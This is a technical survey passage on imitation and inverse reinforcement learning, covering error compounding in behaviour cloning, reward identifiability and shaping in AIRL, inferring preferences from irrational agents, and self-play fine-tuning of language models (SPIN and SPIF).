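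Asking the expert for corrections therefore stops errors from compounding on the road with a verge, where the gap is of order $\epsilon H$. It may not help on the road with a ditch, because the expert can say what it would do in the ditch but cannot get out either. Recoverability also depends on the reward class, since a ditch does no harm under a reward that ignores where the car is.

Tasks where mistakes are hard to recover from remain difficult with the game. Swamy and colleagues proved that, without recoverability, a learner whose action probabilities are wrong by $\kappa$ in a single state can have a gap of order $\kappa H^2$ if it passes through that state at every step. To keep the gap proportional to $H$, the learner has to make errors less often as episodes get longer. The game detects such errors, but the policy still has to be precise enough to avoid them.

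### When cloning does not compound

The classic analysis holds the error per step fixed while the episode gets longer. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this can be too pessimistic, because longer demonstrations also contain more information. They studied cloning with the usual log loss. Their main result assumes the following:

- The class of policies $\Pi$ from which the learner chooses contains the expert's policy.
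- The total reward of an episode always lies between 0 and some number $R$.
- The class is finite. Related bounds hold for infinite classes with a suitable measure of their size.
- The expert is deterministic, though it need not be optimal.

With $N$ independent demonstrations, the cloned policy then satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$V(\pi_E) - V(\pi) \;\le\; \frac{8R \log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}.$$

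The horizon $H$ does not appear directly in the bound. If the only reward is 1 point for reaching the destination, $R = 1$ and the length of the trip does not affect the bound. If every step can earn a point, $R = H$ and the bound grows in proportion to $H$, whereas the older bound grows with $H^2$.

The reason is easiest to see when all the policies in the class are deterministic. Here a policy counts as bad if it would disagree with the expert at least once in more than a fraction $p$ of episodes. The chance that a given bad policy agrees with all $N$ demonstrations is at most $(1-p)^N$, which is less than $e^{-pN}$, so the chance that at least one bad policy in the class agrees with them all is at most $|\Pi| e^{-pN}$. Setting this bound equal to $\delta$ gives $p = \log(|\Pi|/\delta)/N$, so with probability at least $1-\delta$, any policy that fits all the demonstrations disagrees with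 the expert in at most this fraction of episodes.

This share is measured on the expert's drives, but the probability of a disagreement somewhere in the episode is the same when the learner drives, because the two take the same actions and face the same states until they first disagree. Episodes without a disagreement earn the same reward, and the others lose at most $R$, so the gap is at most $pR$. Foster and colleagues extend the argument to policies that assign probabilities to actions, by measuring the distance between distributions over whole trajectories.

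A task with 20 states and 4 actions has $4^{20}$ deterministic policies that use the same rule at every step. By the simple argument, 307 demonstrations are enough to keep $p$ below 10% with 95% confidence, for episodes of any length. If the policy can have a separate rule for each of 100 steps, there are $4^{2000}$ policies, and the number of demonstrations rises to about 27,800. In this case, the number depends on the horizon because longer episodes make the policy class larger. Most neural policies reuse the same parameters at every step, so the first case is more relevant in practice.

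Foster and colleagues tested the prediction with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game Beamrider, scaling the rewards so that the expert's average total stayed the same at every horizon. The cloned policies had the same architecture as the expert, and their gap to the expert did not grow noticeably with the horizon. The gap did grow in a task where a language model had to close a sequence of brackets in the right order. Longer sequences need a more complex policy, which again enlarges the policy class.

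The results on Hopper with one demonstration do not contradict this, because when $N = 1$ the bound is larger than the total reward and so rules nothing out.

### What advantage is left to the game

The game cannot always do better than cloning, either. Foster and colleagues constructed a problem with two states, two actions and only two candidate policies, in which every imitation algorithm has an expected gap of at least order $H/N$. This limit holds even if the algorithm knows the effects of all actions and can question the expert, and even if each mistake loses only one point. If the expert acts at random, cloning's guarantee weakens to order $H\sqrt{\log|\Pi|/N}$ when every step can earn a point. The number of demonstrations needed then grows with $H^2$ again, but questioning the expert cannot improve on that in general.

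The game's advantage is clearer when each step needs its own rule. For a deterministic expert in an environment with $S$ states, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues proved that cloning's expected gap is of order $SH^2/N$, and that no algorithm can improve on this without knowing the transitions, even if it can query the expert. With known transitions, their algorithm Mimic-MD achieves $SH^{3/2}/N$, which is better by a factor of 10 when $H = 100$. It copies the expert in every state that the demonstrations cover and matches distributions only for the rest. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, proved that Mimic-MD can run efficiently. They also found that knowing the expert is optimal helps. In tasks with three states and a reward only at the end, an algorithm that uses this fact has a gap of order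 $1/N$ at any horizon, whereas the gap must grow with the horizon if the algorithm doesn't use it.

Mimic-MD's mixture of copying and matching makes sense because matching alone can be worse than copying. Xu and colleagues give an example with one step and two states, each of which occurs half the time. By chance, 4 of 10 demonstrations start in the first state and 6 in the second. The demonstrations show the correct action in both states, so a cloned policy makes no mistakes. But the expert takes the correct action in the first state in only 40% of the demonstrations, while that state comes up in 50% of episodes overall. A learner that takes the wrong action there one time in five therefore matches the data as well as one that is always right, since both have a total mismatch of 0.2. The learner that errs can have a gap of 0.1, against 0 for cloning. In tasks made up of many such unconnected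 states, the worst-case gap from occupancy matching is of order $H\sqrt{S/N}$. Cloning's bound is smaller once there are more than about $SH^2$ demonstrations.

The other case where the game could improve on cloning is when the policy class does not contain the expert. If even the best policy in the class disagrees with the expert on a share $\epsilon_0$ of steps, cloning with a loss that counts wrong actions can lose extra reward on the order of $RH\epsilon_0$. Foster and colleagues remove the horizon factor only under a stricter measure of misfit, which compares whole trajectories.

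*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) shows how a learner can benefit from taking its own faults into account. An agent moves along a track with three rows and earns 1 point for each step in the top two. The expert always stays in the middle row. Suppose the learner's policy has a flaw that makes it move down at the second step with probability 0.1, and it never changes row after that. If the learner copies the expert's first step, it goes straight ahead and loses about 10 points in 100 steps, on average, because of the flaw. A learner that has practised with its own later steps learns to move up first, so that the flaw only drops it back into the middle row.

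This works if the reward player can score only whether the agent is in the top two rows. If it could use any reward function, moving to the top row would count as a failure to imitate, and the learner would do better in the game by going straight ahead. The learner's advantage here comes from the small reward class as well as from practice.

The comparison changes again when several agents react to one another. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-state game in which an opponent can steer a player trained to copy an expert's actions into a state that sensible play never reaches, and beat it there. Querying the expert prevents this, but no amount of demonstration data does.

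### The cost of practice

Practice can take a huge number of attempts. In the 2021 paper, Swamy and colleagues consider a tree in which every action leads to a new branch. With two actions at each of 30 steps, the tree has about a billion paths. A best response to a reward may require finding the right path among them, whereas cloning only has to choose between two actions at each of 30 points.

The 2023 paper formalizes this as a lower bound. In some tasks, standard inverse reinforcement learning needs a number of interactions that grows exponentially with the horizon to reduce its gap from the expert to half the maximum value. This seems wasteful, since the demonstrations already show the way through the tree. The remedy is to start the learner at states from the demonstrations. It tries a random action there, follows its current policy to the end of the episode, and learns which actions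 lead to good results. The number of interactions needed in each round then grows only with the cube of the horizon, ignoring other factors.

But the guarantee goes back to $\epsilon H^2$, because the learner practises from states it might not reach by itself. Swamy and colleagues therefore also propose a mixture called FILTER, which starts some episodes at the expert's states and the others at the usual starting point. Its bound is the smaller of the two guarantees, each with its own training error, but nobody has proved that the mixture makes both errors small at once.

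The experiments tested FILTER on three simulated robots and two mazes, with 25 demonstrations each. Cloning already matched the expert on the robots, so those tasks were made harder by sometimes replacing the learner's action with a random one. FILTER learned faster than an improved version of GAIL on four of the five tasks. It worked best in the mazes when every episode started at one of the expert's states, and on the robots when half of them did. Such starts are usually possible in a simulator, but a real robot cannot start in the middle of a stride.

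### When the reward is simpler than the expert

The results so far assume either a limited class of policies, as in Foster and colleagues, or a limited class of rewards, as in Syed and Schapire. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, compare the two assumptions in a single-step problem, where the expert gives one correct answer to each question and there may be many others. For example, a mathematical proof can be worded in millions of ways. The policy class has to be large enough to include the expert's wording, while a reward only needs to separate correct answers from wrong ones. They show that when the expert is always right, assuming a small reward class is strictly weaker than assuming a small policy class.

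Maximum likelihood, which is the same as minimising the log loss, can fail under this weaker assumption. Suppose every question has two possible answers, 0 and 1, and there are two candidate rewards. Only 0 is correct under the true reward, while both answers are correct under the other. The demonstrator always answers 0, which fits both rewards. If the learner may choose any policy that gives only correct answers under one of the candidates, it can maximise the likelihood by answering 0 on every question in the data and 1 on every new one.

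Maximum likelihood can still fail with a smaller policy class. Suppose the learner considers just one policy for each reward, which picks uniformly at random among the answers that are correct under that reward. A question has 11 correct answers under the true reward and 10 under a rival reward. Only one answer is correct under both, and the expert always gives that one. The rival's policy gives each demonstration a probability of 1/10, and the true reward's policy gives it 1/11. Maximum likelihood therefore selects the rival's policy, which is wrong nine times out of ten, and more data only increases that policy's likelihood advantage.

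Joshi and colleagues use a version of multiplicative weights instead. Every candidate reward starts with a weight of 1, and the learner takes the questions one at a time:

1. Give the answer with the most weight behind it, adding up the weights of all the rewards under which it is correct.
2. Look at the expert's answer, and set the weight to 0 for every reward under which that answer is wrong.
3. Double the weight of every reward under which the expert's answer is correct and the learner's is not.

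Nobody tells the learner whether its own answer was right. But the total weight never increases, because the learner's answer had at least as much weight behind it as the expert's. The rewards that lose their weight in step 2 therefore weigh at least as much as the ones that double. The true reward never loses its weight, and it doubles each time the learner makes a mistake. After $M$ mistakes its weight is $2^M$, which cannot exceed the initial total, the number of candidates $|\mathcal{R}|$. So

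$$M \le \log_2 |\mathcal{R}|.$$

With a million candidates, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes, no matter how many questions it faces or how many answers each question has. In both examples above, it makes none because the shared answer is correct under both rewards.

To answer new questions, the learner picks one of its $m$ past policies at random. If the expert is always right, the learner's error rate falls in proportion to $\log|\mathcal{R}|/m$. If the expert is sometimes wrong, the gap between the learner's success rate and the expert's shrinks more slowly, at a rate approaching $\sqrt{\log|\mathcal{R}|/m}$. Joshi and colleagues believe that Syed and Schapire's theorem can be adapted to give the slower rate in all cases by treating each candidate reward as one feature. The new method is essentially the 2007 game with a single step.

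The result is about how much data is needed, not how much computation. A reward model with a thousand 32-bit parameters has $2^{32{,}000}$ possible settings. The bound then allows 32,000 mistakes, which may be tolerable, but the algorithm as written would have to store a weight for every setting.

It also doesn't need to identify the true reward. In the example with answers 0 and 1, every answer that the expert and the learner give is acceptable under both rewards, so the rewards' weights stay equal, and the learner still answers every question correctly.

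## Whether the learned reward describes what the expert wants

Imitation can succeed without identifying the true reward, as in Joshi and colleagues' example. Identifying it matters when someone wants to use the reward afterwards, for instance to train a robot with a different body, predict what people will do when circumstances change, or find out what they value.

Three separate objects in the game go by the name of reward:

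- The expert's true reward is what the expert is trying to achieve. The learner never sees it.
- The dual reward is the set of prices at which a learner with an entropy bonus chooses to behave like the expert.
- The discriminator's output measures how much more often the expert visits a state-action pair than the current learner does.

In the one-state example, where the expert chose the first of two actions 80% of the time, the dual reward was the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities. The discriminator's reward was 0.69 for both actions once the learner matched the expert. Neither is enough to determine the true reward, because the expert might vary its choices on purpose, or might always want the first action and choose the second by mistake 20% of the time.

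A flat reward cannot train a new policy, because every policy is equally good under it. A new environment may also contain state-action pairs that neither the expert nor the learner ever visited. For those pairs, the formula for the best discriminator gives zero divided by zero, so the trained network's output is arbitrary. A discriminator saved earlier in training would not be flat, but it would only reflect how an unfinished learner differed from the expert. Ho and Ermon were interested in the policy, and *Calibrating Energy-based Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) notes that they deliberately bypassed the reward and did not analyse it.

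### Rewards that explain the same behaviour

Although the dual reward is not flat, it is not unique. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy, and its extreme case is the zero reward, which fits any behaviour. They suggested choosing the reward under which the expert's policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin, but that reward is not necessarily the true one. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Amin and Singh add that rescaling a reward leaves behaviour unchanged, and that observing behaviour in one environment may not distinguish two quite different rewards.

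An entropy bonus rules out the extreme case. As Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out, a constant reward then no longer explains every behaviour, because an expert with nothing to gain would act as randomly as possible. But the bonus does not remove a subtler ambiguity called potential shaping. Take any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and change the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ to

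$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\, \Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over an episode, all the added terms cancel except $-\Phi(s_0)$, which no action can change. The first step adds $\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)$ and the second adds $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)$, so the terms in $s_1$ cancel, and the same happens for each later state. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that, apart from rescaling, changes of this form are the only ones that preserve the best policy whatever the transition probabilities are.

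Shaping does no harm until the environment changes. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a three-state example, adapted here to a car, with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$. At a junction, the car can turn left to place A or right to place B, and from either place it can only drive back. The expert likes being at A and dislikes being at B. Shaping the reward in the first row of the table with a potential of 1 at A, −1 at B and 0 at the junction gives the second row.

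| | Turn left | Turn right | At A | At B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Shaped reward | +0.9 | −0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Both rewards make turning left the best choice. Suppose roadworks swap the two roads, so that a left turn leads to B. A learner trained on the true reward will turn right, but one trained on the shaped reward will keep turning left and visit B every time, because shaping moved the reward from the destination to the turn.

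Economists know a version of this problem from Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change when policy changes, so a rule fitted to past behaviour is a poor guide to the effects of a new policy. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, cite him to explain why finding some reward that fits is not enough. They also worked out exactly which rewards fit. If the expert is optimal with an entropy bonus of the usual size, the candidates are

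$$R(s,a) = \log \pi_E(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s'),$$

where $v$ can be any function of the state. Each choice of $v$ gives a different reward, and $v$ is then the expert's value function under that reward. With 100 states and 5 actions, a reward consists of 500 numbers. The policy fixes 400 of them, since the probabilities in each state must sum to 1, and leaves one free number per state.

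Setting $v$ to zero gives the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities. Cao and colleagues interpret this as assuming that the expert is myopic. If no state has a better future than any other, the expert must have chosen each action for its immediate reward. In the car example, an observer who made this assumption would conclude that the driver values turning left for its own sake.

### Recovering a reward from the discriminator

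The discriminator in GAIL produces a flat reward because its best output depends on the learner as well as the expert. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016) found a way to separate the learner's influence from the expert's in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*. An energy-based model gives each possible object $x$ an energy $E(x)$ and a probability of $e^{-E(x)}/Z$, so objects with lower energy are more probable. Ziebart and colleagues' formula for paths is an energy-based model in which the energy is the negative of the reward. $Z$ sums a term for every possible path, so computing it is feasible only in small environments.

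A generative adversarial network can get round this if the generator's own probabilities are known. Those of an image generator usually are not, but a policy's are. Finn and colleagues put them directly into the discriminator:

$$D(\zeta) = \frac{e^{R(\zeta)}/Z}{e^{R(\zeta)}/Z + \pi(\zeta)},$$

where $R(\zeta)$ is the total learned reward along the path $\zeta$ and $\pi(\zeta)$ is the probability that the current policy produces it. Training only has to find $R$ and $Z$. The discriminator is at its best when $e^{R(\zeta)}/Z$ equals the expert's probability for every path, whatever the learner is doing at the time. Finn and colleagues proved that training it follows the same gradient as fitting the energy-based model to the demonstrations by maximum likelihood, and that it yields an estimate of $Z$ from sampled paths along the way. The learner's goal becomes the learned reward plus an entropy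 bonus.

In the one-state example, $D$ still equals one half for both actions once the learner matches the expert. But the term $e^R/Z$ inside the discriminator must then be 0.8 for the first action and 0.2 for the second, so the two rewards differ by $\log 4$, as in the dual reward.

Finn and colleagues' work was theoretical. When Fu and colleagues implemented it, the discriminator overfitted whole paths, and the method scored 461 on a simulated ant on which GAIL scored 1,359. Their own method, AIRL, judges one step at a time. A direct translation to single steps would learn $\log \pi_E(a \mid s)$, which in the junction example rewards the left turn. They therefore gave the discriminator more structure:

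$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')} + \pi(a \mid s)}, \qquad f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma\, h(s') - h(s).$$

Two networks, $g$ and $h$, are trained together. The network $h$ has the form of a shaping potential, so it can absorb any shaping. The network $g$ depends only on the current state, and it is the one a user takes to a new environment.

The split works because of a formula for the expert. When actions have certain results and the true reward depends only on the state, an expert with an entropy bonus satisfies

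$$\log \pi_E(a \mid s) = R^*(s) + \gamma\, V^*(s') - V^*(s),$$

where $V^*$ is the expert's value function. This has the same shape as $f$, so $g = R^*$ and $h = V^*$ is one solution. To show that it is the only one, apart from added constants, Fu and colleagues needed a condition on the environment. They call two states linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and links can form chains. Shaping normally makes the reward depend on the next state and therefore on the action. A function of the current state can hide such a term only if every state that can come next has the same potential. If all states are linked, the potential must be the same everywhere, and only a constant remains unknown.

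The junction example fails this condition. A and B are linked, but neither is linked to the junction, because the car always alternates between the junction and either A or B. Adding 1 to the reward at the junction and subtracting $1/0.9 \approx 1.11$ at both A and B would not change the driver's behavior. If the car could also wait at the junction, all three states would be linked, and the bonus would show up as a tendency to wait there.

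### A blocked maze and an ant with two bad legs

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, where only one state had a reward. AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant when $g$ depended only on the state, but recovered a shaped version of that reward when $g$ could also depend on the action.

They then learned rewards in one environment and used them to train new policies in another. In the first task, a point had to reach a goal in a maze, and the way around the wall was on the left in the demonstrations but on the right in the test. In the second, they learned a reward for running from demonstrations by an intact four-legged "ant" and tested it on an ant with its two front legs shrunk and disabled. The table gives average scores over five runs.

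| What moves to the new environment | Maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL reward, states only | −8.8 | 130.3 |
| AIRL reward, states and actions | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Whole-path reward, states only | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| Whole-path reward, states and actions | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAIL's policy, without retraining | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| The true reward | −8.5 | 315.5 |

In the maze, the state-only reward was almost as good as the true one. The rewards that included actions led the point back along the old route, which was now blocked. The ant trained on the state-only reward scored 41% as high as the one trained on the true reward. It turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, a gait absent from the demonstrations. All the other learned rewards left the ant unable to move forwards.

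Restricting the reward to states lowers performance when the environment stays the same. In the original HalfCheetah environment, AIRL scored 1,840 when the reward included actions and 892 when it did not. A designer therefore has to decide in advance whether the reward will need to work in a different environment.

### Where the guarantee fails

The condition about linked states requires that a state can lead to two others, but not that the expert can choose between them. Kim and colleagues describe an environment where every action leads to a state drawn at random. All the states are linked, but an expert who gets 10 extra points in one of them cannot reach it more often, and therefore acts at random, just like an expert with a constant reward. Nobody could tell the two experts apart by watching them, but they would behave very differently in an environment where actions affected the next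 state.

Cao and colleagues criticise Fu and colleagues for being imprecise about the role of actions, and give a corrected result. If transitions are deterministic, or if each state has as many independent actions as possible next states, an observer can recover a state-only reward up to a constant if and only if all the states are linked.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) proposed a different repair in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They require $P - I$ to have a rank of one less than the number of states, where $P$ is the matrix of transition probabilities under the expert's policy and $I$ is the identity matrix. They consider this condition easy to satisfy in practice. But the random environment also satisfies it, and its reward cannot be recovered, so the condition is not sufficient. Their proof assumes its conclusion, because it solves the equations for the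 case where the unwanted part of the reward is zero.

Their practical advice does not depend on that proof. Many people run AIRL with soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm that adds an entropy bonus and reuses old data. Zhang and colleagues show that if the expert had no such bonus, the learned reward has to compensate with a term that depends on the expert's policy, and therefore on the original environment. They recommend learning the reward with proximal policy optimisation, which can run without the bonus, and using soft actor-critic only for training in the new environment. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also attributes failures of transfer to the choice of algorithm.

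A state-only reward can still depend on the wrong parts of the state. *Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States* (2025) considers simulated ants with different pairs of disabled legs. The ants' torsos move in much the same way, but their legs end up in different positions, so a reward that depends on leg positions transfers badly. The proposed method bases the reward on features that the environments share, such as the torso's motion.

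### What a second environment or discount factor adds

An observer can learn more about the reward by seeing the same expert in two situations. Suppose the expert at the junction has an entropy bonus. With $\gamma = 0.9$, both rewards in the earlier table predict a left turn 86% of the time. With $\gamma = 0.1$, a driver who likes A turns left only 55% of the time, because the reward comes one step later and is heavily discounted. A driver who likes the turn itself gets the reward at once and still turns left 86% of the time. Swapping the roads would also distinguish the two rewards.

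Cao and colleagues generalise this to two experts who share a reward but have different discount factors or act in environments with different transition probabilities. By the earlier formula, each policy leaves one unknown number per state. Because both policies must give the same reward, there is one equation for every state-action pair, which is usually far more equations than unknowns. If the two situations differ enough, the reward is determined up to a constant. In the junction example some ambiguity remains even then. The car cannot wait, so its choices give no information about the reward for being at the junction.

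The calculation requires knowing both discount factors, the transition probabilities and the size of the entropy bonus. It also amplifies errors when the two situations are similar. Even with one environment, the estimated reward is sensitive to sampling error in rare actions, because the formula contains the logarithm of the expert's probabilities. If an action appears three times in 100 observations instead of once, its estimated reward rises by 1.1. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies how errors in the estimated policy affect the estimated reward.

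A deadline can take the place of a second discount factor. An expert with one step left cares only about that step and the final outcome, while one with many steps left also plans ahead. Kim and colleagues studied experts with an entropy bonus and a deadline, in environments where each action has only one possible result in a given state. Ziebart and colleagues' formula for paths applies there, so comparing the probabilities of two paths from the same start gives the difference between their total rewards. Splitting these totals into rewards for single steps requires enough variety in the paths. If every state-action pair can eventually lead to every other, the totals can be split this way for a long enough deadline exactly when the lengths of all the loops in the environment have no common factor greater than 1.

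The junction fails this test because every loop there takes an even number of steps. Allowing the car to wait, however, adds a loop of length 1. Kim and colleagues conclude that a neuroscientist who wants to infer what mice value from how they run through a maze with cheese, scents and traps should use a maze that lets the mouse stay where it is.

More environments do not always help. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that no number of experts is enough to identify the reward when part of the state lies outside their control. For instance, a driver's choice of route cannot reveal whether they hate rain, because no route changes the weather. The paper also notes that an imperfectly identified reward can be enough to train an optimal policy for a new environment.

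How much the remaining ambiguity matters therefore depends on what the reward is used for. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, compare the changes to a reward that a source of data cannot reveal with the changes that make no difference to a given task. The data are sufficient for the task if every change they cannot reveal is also harmless. Demonstrations in one environment are sufficient for training in that environment, but not when the roads may change. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also notes that a unique reward is often unnecessary.

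### Preferences or mistakes

All these results assume that the observer knows how the expert turns a reward into behaviour. They usually assume that the expert acts optimally with an entropy bonus, but people forget, misjudge risks and give in to temptation, often in systematic ways. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer can infer without knowing how rational the person is.

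They describe a person by a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which maps any reward to a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill and biases. An observer who sees the policy $\pi$ has to find a pair for which $p(R) = \pi$. Even knowing exactly what the person would do in every situation does not narrow down the reward, because for any reward there is a planner that maps it to $\pi$. The table shows three pairs that fit any person's policy.

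| Planner | Reward | The person, on this account |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and always returns $\pi$ | 0 everywhere | Wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, otherwise 0 | Wants exactly each thing done |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, otherwise 0 | Hates each thing done and always chooses wrongly |

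Reversing the signs in any pair gives another pair that fits the same behaviour. One of the drivers in Abbeel and Ng's experiment hit as many cars as possible. He may have been a capable driver who wanted to crash, or one who wanted to avoid crashes but always chose the worst actions for doing so. Observing him in a second environment would not distinguish these explanations, because both pairs predict the same behaviour there.

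This matters when a machine acts on the inferred reward. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the machine does, its loss under some possible reward is at least half the worst possible loss. They compare this to Hume's claim that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is.

The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces it. They argue as follows.

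1. Running the planner on the reward produces the person's policy. A pair that fits therefore cannot be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. A few extra lines of code turn the policy into any of the three pairs in the table.
3. Those pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit.
4. A pair that matches our own judgements has to specify how large each bias is, which takes more information. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine.

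The first three steps are proved for programming languages in which the extra lines are short. The fourth is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with evidence that judgements of rationality vary between cultures, between people and with the order of questions, so they cannot follow from behaviour alone. The case against simplicity does not depend on the fourth step, because reversing two signs adds almost nothing to a program, so simplicity cannot distinguish a sensible reward from its exact opposite.

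### Ways out of the argument

One objection Armstrong and Mindermann discuss is that complexity depends on the programming language, and some language gives the right pair the shortest description. They agree that such a language exists, but it would already have to contain the answer.

Another objection is that a complexity measure that counts running time might exclude the second pair in the table, because its planner has to work out the person's decision again for every action it considers. One reply is that a planner could recognise this reward from its program and work out the decision only once. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but an observer could get around this requirement by using one pair in half of the states and another in the rest.

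A more substantial proposal treats people as rational by explaining their biases as the best use of limited time and brainpower. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this extremely difficult to carry out, and they reject its assumption that human goals are roughly those of evolution.

People judge one another's preferences all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions they did not get from observation, such as which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a small set of them, with enough data, would determine the rest. One approach they find promising starts with a nearly rational planner and adjusts it to fit a person's systematic errors.

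By this standard, every earlier method that infers a reward makes normative assumptions. An entropy bonus of known size is an assumption about the planner. Syed and Schapire's rule that the designer fixes the sign of every feature is an assumption about the reward, and it excludes the driver who secretly wants to crash. A learner that only copies the expert doesn't need such assumptions, because every pair of planner and reward that fits the expert's behavior produces that same behavior. The learner needs them when it is supposed to correct the expert's mistakes.

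Knowing how a person reaches a decision might also help identify their reward. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one pair of cards could beat her hand, and Bob is playing very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think, based on his manner, that he holds the winning cards. These rewards are exact opposites but lead to the same action. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could check whether it calculates the odds from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether it calls when the estimated chance of winning is high or low. This works only if variables with names like "probability of winning" represent what their names suggest, and a brain has no variables labelled in this way.

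## The same game in language model training

A language model that learns from written examples only has to answer as well as their writers did, so the ambiguity of rewards is less of an obstacle. In the simplest version of the game, the prompt $x$ is the state, the model's whole response $y$ is a single action, and the policy $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the language model. People or a stronger model supply the demonstrations, and behavioural cloning is called supervised fine-tuning.

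The learner does not influence which prompts it receives, so matching the expert's occupancy measure means giving each response to a prompt as often as the expert would. The game therefore loses one advantage it had in robotics, because a response is a single step with no later states to match. But practice is much easier, because a language model only has to write another response and needs no simulator or body.

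### One network as both players

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024) introduced SPIN, which plays the game with a single network. In each round, the current model $\pi_k$ writes a response $y'$ to every prompt in the training data. A new model $\pi$ then starts as a copy of $\pi_k$ and learns to separate the demonstration $y$ from $y'$. It needs no separate discriminator, because its own probabilities define the reward:

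$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_k(y \mid x)}.$$

A response has a positive reward if the new model gives it a higher probability than the old one did. Training maximises the average of $\log \sigma\bigl(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\bigr)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the demonstration, $y'$ is the model's own response, and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. This raises the demonstration's reward above that of the model's response. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method for learning from comparisons between two responses, uses the same kind of reward.

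The formula comes from the learner's best response. If the learner maximises a reward minus $\beta$ times its KL divergence from $\pi_k$, its best policy is proportional to $\pi_k(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, so the choice of reward determines the policy. Solving for $r$ gives the ratio above plus a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels in the difference between the rewards of two outputs for the same prompt.

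Suppose the expert gives answer A to a prompt 80% of the time and B 20%, while the current model gives each half the time. The objective is highest when A's reward exceeds B's by $\log 4$. With $\beta = 1$, the new model then gives A 80% of the time and matches the expert after one round. With $\beta = 2$, it approaches the expert more slowly, giving A 67%, 74% and 77% of the time after the first three rounds. With $\beta = 1/2$, if each round runs until the objective is at its maximum, the model overshoots to 94%, falls back to 50%, and repeats this cycle forever.

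Real responses are long, and the same one almost never turns up twice. Each response in the data is then either a demonstration or the model's own work, never both, so a wider gap in reward always improves the objective and no finite reward is best. Li and colleagues traced SPIN's instability to this lack of a limit. They identified SPIN as adversarial imitation learning with a reward player whose fee never restrains it, and proposed a different fee:

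$$\psi(r) = \frac{c}{2}\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\!\left[r^2\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[r^2\right]\right).$$

Large rewards now cost the reward player more than they gain. For each response, its best choice is

$$r^*(x,y) = \frac{1}{c} \cdot \frac{\pi_E(y \mid x) - \pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_E(y \mid x) + \pi(y \mid x)} = \frac{2D - 1}{c},$$

where $D$ is the output of the best discriminator. This always lies between $-1/c$ and $1/c$. In the example with $c = 1$, the first round's rewards are 0.23 for A and −0.43 for B. The learner ends up minimising a chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i (p_i - q_i)^2 / q_i$, between the expert and an equal mixture of the expert and itself. The bound on the reward also tightens their convergence guarantee, in which the error grows with the square of the largest possible reward.

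The practical algorithm, SPIF, trains the new model's log ratio toward $1/c$ on demonstrations and $-1/c$ on the old model's responses. Li and colleagues ran three rounds of each method on 50,000 examples from UltraChat, a set of chat conversations. The table shows the average score on four standard tests of knowledge and common sense (ARC, MMLU, HellaSwag and WinoGrande).

| Model | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | SPIN | SPIF |
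|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 63.2 | 64.9 | 64.8 | 66.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.2 | 64.3 | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.9 | 73.3 | 73.4 | 74.0 |

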